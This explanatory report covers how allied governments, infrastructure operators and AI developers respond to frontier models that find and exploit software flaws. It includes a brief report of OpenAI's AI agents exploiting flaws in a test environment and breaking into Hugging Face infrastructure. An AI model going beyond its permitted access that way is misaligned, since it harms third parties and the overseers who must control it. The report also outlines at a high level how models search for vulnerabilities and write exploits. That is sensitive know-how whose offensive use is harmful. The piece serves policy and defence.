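# How allied democracies and AI developers discuss protecting banks, energy and telecoms from AI-enabled cyberattack

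## What governments, infrastructure operators and AI developers discuss

Banks, power companies and telephone networks run on software, and nearly all software contains mistakes that an intruder can use. The newest frontier models, as the most capable general-purpose AI models are known, can find these mistakes quickly and can often write code to exploit them. Since April 2026 the governments of the United States and allied democracies have been discussing this problem with the companies that train frontier models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They do this through private meetings, published warnings, test laboratories and access programmes.

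Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger a country's economy or safety. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, lists energy, water, transport, communications, healthcare and financial services among them. Banking, energy and telecoms get most of the attention because the others cannot run for long without them. The companies and public bodies that run these systems, called operators, use both ordinary office IT and operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as the breakers in a substation. CISA, the US government's civilian cyber agency, has warned that many operational technology products have weak authentication, keep few logs and come with insecure default passwords.

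### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a bank uses a router to connect its branches, a power company uses the same model to connect to its substations, and a telecom company has bought it too. The router's software has a mistake in how it reads incoming messages. If a message is a certain length, the router runs any code the sender has put inside. This mistake is a vulnerability, and specialists call it a zero-day while the manufacturer does not know about it.

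A researcher finds the fault in January. She writes a short program, called an exploit, that sends the message and takes over a test router. She needs the exploit because a manufacturer may reasonably doubt a claim without proof. She sends everything to the manufacturer privately. Its engineers reproduce the fault, correct the software and check that the correction breaks nothing else. In March they publish the corrected version, called the patch.

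No customer is safer until it installs the patch. The telecom company tries the patch on spare equipment and installs it everywhere within two weeks. The bank waits for a weekend when it can stop payments for an hour. The power company cannot restart its substation routers before planned maintenance in September. Some of the routers are so old that the manufacturer no longer writes patches for them, so the company's engineers have to isolate or replace them. Meanwhile, anyone can compare the old software with the new to find the flaw and work out how to exploit it. A flaw that is known but not yet patched everywhere is called an N-day. From March to September the power company is in more danger than it was in February, when only the researcher and the manufacturer knew about the flaw.

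The router is fictional, but delays like this are common. Thapa and colleagues say they happen because infrastructure has to operate continuously, engineers get few windows for testing, and old equipment is connected to new. A single router can also matter a great deal, even without an attack. MeriTalk reported in *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* that the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed an improperly configured router for a recent nationwide halt to airline traffic.

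### Why the same model helps attacker and defender

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method for finding software vulnerabilities with an Anthropic model. The researchers place a program and its source code in a computer environment sealed off from the internet and give the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model rates each of the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then take one file each, starting with the most promising. Each copy reads the code, guesses what could go wrong and runs the program to check. It then either reports that it found nothing or submits a bug report with a demonstration exploit and steps to reproduce it. A final copy filters out false or trivial reports.

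The router manufacturer's engineers need that report to make the repair, but an attacker could use it just as well, and the search is the same for either purpose. Carlini and colleagues say that they did not train the model for either, and that the skill came with general improvement in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The search is also cheap. A thousand runs against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, plus several dozen other findings.

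After a flaw is found, an attacker needs only one working exploit and one operator who has not patched, while defenders need the manufacturer to write a patch and every customer to install it. A model can speed up the search for flaws, and probably the writing of patches, but it cannot bring forward the maintenance period in which a power company installs them. So a model that is equally good at attack and defence may still favour attackers for a while.

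Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could gain in the short term if developers release models carelessly, but they expect defenders to benefit more in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program masses of random input until it crashes. Fuzzers caused similar worries when they first appeared and are now a standard defence. The comparison is fair for a web browser, whose maker can update most users within days, but much weaker for a substation. In *When machines attack*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (the central banks' own bank), Yong (2026) says that AI also helps both sides in finance, by reducing the skill, time and money needed for a sophisticated attack and by helping defenders find flaws and respond to incidents faster.

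### Who takes part, and what each of them knows

Nobody in these talks can see the whole path of the router flaw.

AI developers learn what a model can do before anyone else, and they may hold long lists of flaws the model has found, but they do not know which substations contain parts with those flaws.

**Software and equipment suppliers** know their own code and, for closed products, are usually the only ones who can write the patch.

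**Operators** know what equipment they have, where it is, what depends on it and when they can switch it off, but they tend to learn of a flaw only when the supplier publishes a notice. Cooperation between operators and AI developers still looks limited. In December 2026, *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026) reported that experts at a Washington event were urging the two groups to cooperate more.

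**Cyber agencies** have intelligence about who is attacking whom, and how. In the United States, CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) covers civilian government and infrastructure, and the National Security Agency (NSA) covers the most sensitive government networks. Britain and New Zealand each have a National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Australia has the Australian Cyber Security Centre, and Canada has the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Those four centres belong to their countries' signals-intelligence agencies, so they can watch foreign hackers but cannot always tell a bank what they saw. The five countries form the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, supports and advises member states but is not backed by an intelligence service. Agencies also publish some of what they know. *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*,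 from NASCUS, describes a CISA review of flaws from fiscal years 2024 and 2025, meant as a baseline before the use of AI to find flaws becomes widespread.

**Finance ministries and central banks** know how banks depend on one another and on common suppliers. A supervisor may notice that a dozen banks use the same payment processor, while each bank sees only its own contract. Unlike most cyber agencies, supervisors can also give banks orders. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments created after the 2008 financial crisis, watches for risks that cross borders.

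**Model testers** can compare rival developers' models on the same tasks, sometimes before release. The two main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an AISI summary reprinted by OODA Loop, describes how the institute moved from chat questions to capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden text, and then to simulated multi-step attacks. AISI uses simulated networks, so an operator learns little from the results about how its own network would fare.

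### Claude Mythos Preview and the events that followed

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which claimed that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company said the model had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it, though Carlini and colleagues concede that the flaw was not critical. The model also chained together several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

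Outsiders could check little of this. Software maintainers had by then fully patched under 1 per cent of the potential flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. For some of these it published hashes, short digital fingerprints it can later use to prove what it held in April. Contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases. The claim of thousands of serious flaws depends on the remaining reports being about as good as that sample.

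Anthropic limited access to the model to eleven partners, including JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, through a programme for defenders called Project Glasswing. The model's ability to find flaws was only part of the reason. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned about its ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine these into complete attacks. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced working exploits from a set of Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. The company wanted to give defenders a head start, and said it needed better safeguards against dangerous outputs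 before it could release models of this class widely.

White wrote in *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks* that Anthropic agreed to slow the launch in response to a backlash. But the 7 April announcement had already ruled out general release, so outside pressure can at most have reinforced that decision.

Anthropic also said it was in ongoing discussions with US officials about the model. At the time, it was fighting the Defense Department in court over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. The department had made the designation earlier in the year, after a dispute over limits on using Anthropic's models in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

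The main events after the announcement were these:

- In April the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, met American banks about the model, according to a Financial Times report that White cites.
- On 12 June the US Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it lifted on 30 June, as Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a research brief for Congress.
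- On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned business leaders that frontier models would transform hacking within months.
- On 31 August Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, told G20 finance ministers and central bankers that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the financial system, Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*.
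- On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded programme with three levels of access for vetted security professionals, into which the Glasswing members will move.
- On 2 December CISA, the NSA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*.

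### Five forms of engagement

| Form | Who starts it | What the parties exchange | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | An agency, or a developer that has found something | Advice, or details of a flaw | Nobody |
| Testing | A developer or a state institute, by agreement | The model in one direction, results in the other | The two parties, as far as their agreement goes |
| Controlled access | The developer | Use of the model, in return for vetting and a defensive purpose | The user, through the developer's terms |
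| Review before release | A government | The model and safety evidence, in return for clearance or objections | The developer, if a law or order requires review; otherwise nobody |
| Incident reporting | The developer or the victim | An account of what happened | Whoever has a legal duty to report; otherwise nobody |

The June warning gave banks and power companies advice but imposed no requirements on them. In the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the NSA published, the agency heads told executives to reduce their exposure to the internet, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, tighten access and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that none of this was new. CNA's *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* noted that CISA had also recently cut the time US government officials have to deal with serious flaws in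 their networks to three days. That deadline is binding only within the government.

In December the information went the other way, from developers to government and then to the public. Before publishing research on a possible attack on lattice cryptography, one of the newer ways of protecting data, Anthropic shared it with outside cryptographers and the US government. Matishak and Martin could not establish whether the agencies' joint statement referred to that research. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and The Paypers noted in *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* that they did not identify the affected systems. A bank could conclude from the statement that it should hurry, but not learn what to replace first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still backed the call to upgrade encryption, according to the Associated Press in *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call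 to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026).

Testing produces more specific knowledge. AISI found that Mythos Preview was stronger than earlier models but could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, Help Net Security reported in *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. AISI and the British NCSC also jointly wrote advice for defenders, according to The Decoder. Other work is less visible to the public. US intelligence agencies had early access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic employees work with the NSA, according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber ops in months*.

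With *controlled access*, the developer chooses the users, as Anthropic does in Glasswing and OpenAI does in Daybreak. A government can override that choice. In late June, Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that the company was restoring access for selected organisations after the US government allowed it. While that permission was required, the arrangement worked much like a state licence.

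*Review before release* was the least settled form in the months after the announcement. The American Action Forum wrote in *The Mythos Breakthrough* that White House officials were considering earlier government access to models and safety reviews, but disagreed over whether the reviews should be mandatory and what they should cover. A voluntary review lets officials see a model early but not block its release.

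Many banks and utilities already have to tell a regulator about serious breaches, but *incident reporting* now also needs to cover attacks that come from an AI developer's own systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had exploited flaws in a test environment and broken into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since called for faster reporting and for secure channels between governments, operators and technical experts, Rai reported in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*.

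### The main views

People who agree on these facts still disagree about what the talks should achieve. Much of the disagreement comes from different views on how much danger the models add and whether giving defenders access gets systems repaired.

- **Early warning and basic security:** governments should tell operators early what is coming and press them to patch, isolate and replace equipment, since those measures work against any attacker.
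- **Access for allied defenders:** the strongest models should go quickly to banks, utilities and agencies in allied countries, because a programme centred on American companies leaves everyone else's systems exposed.
- **Joint defence:** allied states share suppliers, networks and adversaries, so they should find flaws, repair them and respond to attacks together.
- **Government control:** a capability this dangerous is a matter of national security, and the state should decide who may use it, which in practice means that Washington decides for its allies, as Stanciuc (2026) described in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*.
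- **National fallback:** a country that relies on foreign models needs something of its own to turn to, because an outage or a decision abroad could cut it off, a danger that Australia's banking regulator has raised, according to iTnews' promotional feature *Frontier AI Is Rewriting Cyber Risk*.
- **Legal duties:** voluntary talks last only while every party finds them convenient, so legislatures should require testing, reporting and repair by law.

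## The case for early warning and basic security

Supporters of this view think the talks should mainly give operators time to prepare. Suppose the power company with the faulty routers had heard in January that AI models would soon find thousands of flaws. It could have spent the spring listing its routers, taking their control pages off the internet and scheduling an extra maintenance period. It could have done all this without knowing about the flaw or using the model that found it.

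Developers can give early warning because they see a new model first, and governments can make sure the right people hear it, since most bank chiefs will take a call from the Treasury. The accompanying advice is mostly old, which supporters consider an advantage. They argue that attackers still usually get in through unpatched software, weak passwords and equipment exposed to the internet, so fixing these makes an operator safer whatever the next model can do.

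In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other signatories published an open letter urging governments and technology companies to act at once, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*. Several signatories sell security products and so gain from alarm, but their warning matches what cyber agencies have been telling operators.

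### Old methods at greater speed

The best recent evidence for concentrating on the basics comes from CISA, which announced on 30 November that it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used language models to automate stages of a break-in. The targets included federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure companies. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, the agency found that these tools did not change the attackers' techniques or the flaws they targeted. The tools let attackers work faster and try more organisations and more ways in. CISA therefore gave much the same advice as the Five Eyes agencies had in June, but in more detail. It recommended, for instance, logins that a fake web page cannot steal and networks divided so that one break-in does not spread.

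CISA's alert shows that attackers equipped with AI still find plenty of basic security failings to exploit. CISA did not give the number of incidents, so the share of all intrusions that start with one cannot be calculated from the alert.

Attacks on physical equipment have followed the same pattern. In December 2025 the FBI, CISA and the NSA warned that pro-Russian hacktivist groups were reaching control devices in water, food and energy companies. The groups got in through poorly secured remote-desktop connections, which let someone operate a computer over the internet. Attackers can exploit such connections without a zero-day or a frontier AI model. *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a Virginia Department of Health notice passing on the alert, mentions physical damage in some cases. Some operators had to run their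 plants by hand, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Target Global Critical Infrastructure, Agencies Warn*.

Faster attacks still change what counts as adequate security. A small water company may have escaped attack so far only because nobody made the effort, and automated tools reduce the effort needed. MeriTalk reported that Elastic, which sells security software, found that attackers used stolen passwords on average eight minutes after the first infection. Even if the true average is several times longer, a company that reads its security logs each morning will learn of the break-in too late.

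CISA's evidence also covers only the tools that attackers had in 2026. Attackers who could easily produce new exploits might rely less on weak passwords, and the head of New Zealand's cyber agency has told organisations to prepare for a significant increase in vulnerabilities. Some basic measures would still help, since a divided network contains an intruder who came in through an unknown flaw, but faster patching would not help against such a flaw.

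### The meeting of 7 April 2026

Bessent and Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gave the year's best-known warning to the chief executives of some of the largest American banks. They met at the US Treasury on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the press learned of the meeting two days later.

Kevin Hassett, the White House's economic adviser, is one of two officials who have described the meeting on the record. He confirmed it on Fox News. He said that the bankers were already in town and that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks to make sure that they were aware of them", according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He also said there was "definitely a sense of urgency".

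In an interview on 13 April, published in Semafor's *Bessent* (2026), Bessent denied that he had meant to sound the alarm and called the reports "overdramatized". He said the chief executives "happened to be in town", so it was convenient to bring them in to talk about cybersecurity and large language models and hear their thoughts on the way forward. But he also said that both the probability and the severity of cyber risk had got worse. His account differs from Hassett's more in tone than in substance, and neither man mentioned a particular flaw, an instruction to the banks or a deadline.

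*Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (Bloomberg, 2026) cites anonymous sources who said that officials had summoned Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, which was already a Glasswing partner, could not attend. Regulators class all these banks as systemically important, meaning that the failure of any one could damage the wider financial system. Some of the sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the whole system and unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

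The account of how the meeting came together also relies on unnamed sources. According to CNBC, as relayed by OODA Loop, the bank chiefs were in Washington for a board meeting of the Financial Services Forum, their trade association, and were having dinner early in the week when they were called to the Treasury. The Fed declined to comment at the time, and the Treasury did not respond to reporters. So the public can be confident that the meeting happened and of its general subject, but much less certain how alarmed the officials were or what they told the banks beyond the general risk.

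Another of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had briefed senior officials and important companies before the release. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told clients in a memo, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), that the meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection" of Anthropic's talks with the government. This is likely, but the firm inferred it from the dates.

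Banks may have been warning the Treasury as well. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reported from unnamed sources that financial institutions had told Bessent that advanced models could endanger the Fed's payment systems. One of these, Fedwire, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Private alternatives could not handle all of that if Fedwire went down. If Mueller's sources are right, the banks could tell officials which shared system they most needed to keep running, and officials would not have learned this from a meeting that only passed a developer's warning to operators.

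The discussion continued less secretively on 1 May, when the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US financial regulators, held a roundtable on AI and cyber risk with public and private participants. One speaker opened by saying that AI tools were evolving rapidly "much earlier than many expected" and gave Mythos as the example (Federal Reserve, 2026).

### Briefings in Australia, Canada and Britain

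During a visit to Australia in early April, Anthropic staff met the companies that run the country's energy, water, telecom, health and transport services. They described how attackers could use advanced models to disrupt those services and urged the companies to prepare. They did not mention Mythos Preview, which was about to appear, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic briefed critical infrastructure providers on AI threat*. The Australian Department of Home Affairs confirmed the meetings and said it was preparing further briefings for operators.

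The American banks thus heard about a particular model, while the Australian operators heard about a trend. Both warnings called for the same repairs, but an early warning is valuable mainly because it tells people how soon to act. An engineer who tells her board that attacks will get worse is asking for money in next year's budget. She can ask for the money now if she can say that a developer has a model that finds flaws in every major operating system and will announce it within days. A company may have good reasons not to discuss an unannounced product, but Anthropic had this information and withheld it from the people it was telling to prepare.

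Officials from Canada's finance ministry and central bank met bank executives on 10 April to discuss cybersecurity. A ministry spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that they had talked about AI and Anthropic's new model. The US Treasury gave no comparable account of the American meeting at the time. The Bank of England planned to ask the heads of banks and insurers how they were preparing, according to a Telegraph report that Bloomberg cited.

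New Zealand's government has been more open than most about drawing on its contacts with AI developers when it advises operators. Its National Cyber Security Centre has access to frontier models and is working with their providers to inform its guidance to organisations, according to the centre's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026). It is also talking to vendors that have tested the models. Operators there can benefit from tests they took no part in, provided the agency turns the results into advice they can follow.

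### What the Five Eyes agencies asked of boards

The heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies made the fullest official case for this view in their joint statement of 22 June. Its signatories included Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Nick Andersen, acting director of CISA.

The most quoted line, "The timeline is not years, it is months," is about how soon frontier models will transform both attack and defence. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) took it as a forecast of attacks and called the warning unprecedented. But the agency heads also wrote that adversaries were already using AI, so they cannot have meant that AI-powered attacks would begin months later. Near the end of the text, they wrote more carefully that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months, which gives a board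 a reason to review its plans more than once a year.

Most of the statement is for executives. The agency heads asked them to treat cyber risk as their own responsibility, to give security chiefs authority and money, and to make sure that controls would work in a real incident, not only on paper. They also asked leaders to reconsider "long-standing trade-offs". A power company, for example, may have to choose between keeping a substation running and shutting it down to install a patch. An engineer usually cannot make that choice alone, because the outage costs money and annoys customers, so it makes sense to address the company's leaders.

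The statement leaves boards to work out the specifics. It contains no deadline for installing patches, no measure of how much exposure is too much and no offer of money. The agency heads noted that slow patching is especially risky for operational systems with long update cycles, but did not say how an operator should shorten a cycle that depends on planned outages. They recommended isolating systems that need not be exposed, but warned only that unsupported equipment is a strategic liability. They also urged organisations to use AI for defence, without explaining how a utility might get access to the better models. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable in a text for every kind of organisation in five countries. Still, a well-run bank will have learned little from the statement, and a struggling water company little beyond the fact that it is in trouble.

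### Advice to the British public

In Britain, the advice has reached households. On 2 December Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told BBC radio that he had two bank accounts "to add a bit of resilience" and that others might consider the same. LBC's *AI minister suggests precaution people can take amid threat of cyber attacks* reported that he also said British banks were among the best protected in the world. Downing Street later described the suggestion as his personal view, according to IBTimes UK's *UK AI Minister Says Britons Should Have Second Bank Account* (2026).

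Narayan suggested opening a second bank account two days after the government told Parliament about an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that it believed AI tools had enabled. Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, had already raised the idea in October, when he asked whether people could cope if their only bank went down. His agency counted more cyber incidents that month than in any of the previous 18 months, according to ITPro's *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says*.

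Keeping a second bank account is sensible but has limits. It has to be with a different banking group, because brands with the same owner, such as Lloyds and Halifax, often share computer systems. It also needs money in it, which many people cannot spare. And it would help little if an attack stopped the networks through which all banks pay one another, the failure that worried the American banks. As the BBC pointed out, an ordinary technical fault is more likely than an attack to cause a bank outage, and a second account helps with that too.

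The National Cyber Security Centre gives individuals plainer advice, which is close to what the agency heads told boards in June. It recommends updating software, turning on two-step verification and checking bank statements for payments the customer did not make. It advises anyone who notices something odd to call the bank, check their email account and change any password that may have leaked.

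### Does a warning help without tools?

Critics object that a warning alarms operators without giving them the means to act. A warning does not provide a patch for a zero-day or for unsupported equipment, and Sullivan & Cromwell concede in their memo that software users cannot reasonably discover zero-days themselves. Few companies that specialise in protecting industrial equipment appeared to be in the first group with access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*. After warning the banks about the model, the Treasury was itself trying to get access.

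Sullivan & Cromwell argues that a company can limit the harm from a flaw it does not know about. It can keep a complete list of its devices, so that it knows within an hour whether a new patch applies to any of them. It can also restrict what each system may connect to and tune its alarms to detect an intruder's behaviour. The power company could do all of this for its old routers. The main reason to start early is that the work is tedious and takes months.

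The US government has also begun to offer practical help alongside its warnings. CISA's CI Fortify programme is meant to help operators keep essential services going through a major disruption. Since July, another federal programme, Gold Eagle, has coordinated the search for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, and it is supposed to widen companies' access to advanced models, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. These descriptions come from the White House, which did not say how many operators had been helped or flaws repaired. Still, by starting these programmes, the government in effect conceded that warnings alone were not enough. The critics are right about zero-days and unsupported equipment, but much less so about the exposed control screens and stolen passwords that attackers were still using in November.

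### Who hears a private warning

Only the heads of the largest banks received an invitation on 7 April, and no minister invited the heads of water companies to Washington that week. Regional banks were also left out, though they use much of the same software and have fewer people to maintain it. Rob Kaplan, vice chairman of Goldman Sachs, told a conference in December that banks are making "enormous investments" in security and that the need to fund them is one reason for the growing number of mergers, LBC reported. If large banks find the cost of defence high enough to influence mergers, a rural water utility will probably need more than advice to protect itself.

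Starting with the largest banks was still reasonable. The failure of one would hurt far more people than the failure of a local lender, and executives will discuss weaknesses in private that they would never admit in front of rivals' customers or the press. The news also became public quickly. Within eight days, Sullivan & Cromwell had published its list of precautions for companies of any size. The June statement was public, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) marked its copy as written for small and medium businesses as well as large organisations.

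For published advice to reach a small operator such as a water company, someone has to call, explain which of its devices the warning concerns and answer questions. Senator Elissa Slotkin said at a hearing in November that CISA staff did this in July, after they identified a threat to water systems, and that they briefed states including Michigan. She added that the administration had proposed cutting the programme behind those briefings, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. Private meetings with big banks do little harm if other officials pass the message to everyone else, which in the United States is largely CISA's job.

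### A smaller CISA

CISA lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff, in the first months of President Trump's second term. Virtually all its senior officials had left by mid-2025, according to an internal memo cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The administration's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would cut another $385 million and about 867 posts, including some in infrastructure protection and in the agency's work with outside organisations.

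Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, told Axios in April that "engagement for engagement's sake is usually a huge waste of time." After talks, officials have to follow up on what the participants promised, turn it into policy and ask operators how the danger would look in a real plant. CISA would normally do much of that work. That spring, it would not comment on Mythos, and several people Axios approached kept quiet because of the administration's lawsuit with Anthropic.

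The administration's defenders reply that headcount is a poor measure of security. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, told senators that he did not "necessarily believe more money means more security", and promised to look for gaps before asking for funds. Officials have also argued that a smaller agency can concentrate on federal networks and critical infrastructure. CISA's record in 2026 gives these arguments some support, since the agency, though depleted, still briefed the states in July and responded to AI-assisted break-ins in the autumn.

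But the administration itself has decided that CISA is too small. In September Andersen said at least 250 people had tentative job offers and were waiting for security clearance and other final steps, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans' Way of Life at Risk*. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reported a White House announcement on 25 November that the agency had added more than 200 people, expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months and had a waiver from the usual hiring limits. If all the expected recruits arrive and nobody else leaves, CISA will have replaced about three-fifths of the people it lost. The new staff will also have to get to know the utilities their predecessors worked with.

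Nobody has measured how CISA's staffing cuts affected operators, so it would be wrong to blame any particular failure on them. In August, Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to investigate. They wrote that little was known about the cuts' effects or how CISA had replaced the lost expertise (Greig 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). But an early-warning policy needs people to deliver the warnings, and the United States lost many of those people a year before it needed them most.

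Operators also do not know how much help to expect in future. In a strategy published on 26 October, CISA's leaders committed to focusing on the infrastructure whose loss would do the most damage, and to starting a review of the agency's services within 60 days. They did not identify which services would get less, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026). Small water utilities could be a low priority under this approach, although they have nowhere else to go for help.

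## The case for giving allied defenders access to the strongest models

Even after a good warning, operators and their suppliers still have to find the flaws themselves. People who favour wider access want to give them the strongest models for that search before attackers have anything as good. If the manufacturer of the faulty router had checked its code with a frontier model before selling any units, its engineers might have fixed the mistake then, and the power company would have had nothing to patch in September.

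The same reasoning applies abroad, because allied countries buy much of the same equipment. A flaw in a control unit made in Japan endangers every American utility that has bought one, so Americans gain when the Japanese manufacturer finds the flaw. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, made a political argument in November. "The people defending our democracies should have the most advanced technology on their side," she said, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*.

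Defenders probably have only months before attackers catch up with any given model. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that it expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) estimate in *Beyond Glasswing* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag by about eight months. Eight months from Anthropic's April announcement ended in early December. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by most assessments China will match these capabilities in slightly less than a year, if it has not already. Each new model can give defenders another lead, but only if the vetting is finished before the model appears.

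### How differential access works

Ee and Kraprayoon helped develop the best-known plan for giving defenders such a lead in 2025 at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The plan, which they called differential access, aims to widen the gap between defenders and attackers, both by keeping dangerous models away from attackers and by getting defenders to use them well.

Under the institute's proposal, a developer measures how well its model can hack, on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's highest score on any kind of task counts as its overall score. The developer then decides how widely to release it. Anyone may use a weak model, and the developer may even pay defenders to adopt it. A stronger model goes to users the developer has checked, and the most trusted of them get functions that are blocked for everyone else. The most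 dangerous models go to a handful of defenders, or stay with the organisation that runs them, which can use them to test other people's systems.

To choose the defenders, the developer asks how much damage an attack on each would do and how capable each is of using the model safely. A maker of operating systems scores high on both. Many power and water companies score high on damage but low on capability, because they have old equipment, strict safety rules and few people who understand AI. An attack on an independent security researcher would do little damage, but these researchers can use the model safely, and just one can find a flaw that affects millions of computers. In the router example, the manufacturer would come first, because its engineers can correct the code for all three customers. The power company would get help through the firms that already look after its network.

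Vetting works much like a bank's checks on a new customer. The applicant explains what it wants to use the model for and names the staff who will use it. The developer, or an independent body acting for it, confirms that the organisation exists, verifies the identity of those staff and assesses how well the organisation protects its own systems. Approved users sign in with a physical security key. For the most dangerous models, they may have to work at a terminal in a guarded building.

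The developer then monitors how much defenders use the model, when, and from which accounts. In stricter schemes, it also monitors their prompts and the model's outputs. These records can reveal someone using a defender's stolen login. They can also reveal the defender's weaknesses to the developer, so the institute's researchers suggested encryption techniques that would allow some checks without revealing the underlying data.

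*AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that there is a more effective strategy than tiering access, because defenders still have to find and patch flaws, as they always have. Ee and Kraprayoon would agree that patching is necessary. They compare restricted release to a quarantine, which gives people more time but doesn't cure the disease. The two sides disagree about whether a few extra months justify the restrictions, which depends on how many flaws defenders can fix in that time.

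### Who got into Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the largest trial of the restrictive approach so far. Anthropic promised the roughly 50 original partners up to $100 million in usage credits. They were mainly large technology companies and security firms, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google and Nvidia, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). JPMorganChase is the only bank Capacity names.

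On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The additions covered industries that had few members in the first group, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new members supply code that other organisations rely on. Every new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model, but the company did not specify those requirements in its announcement.

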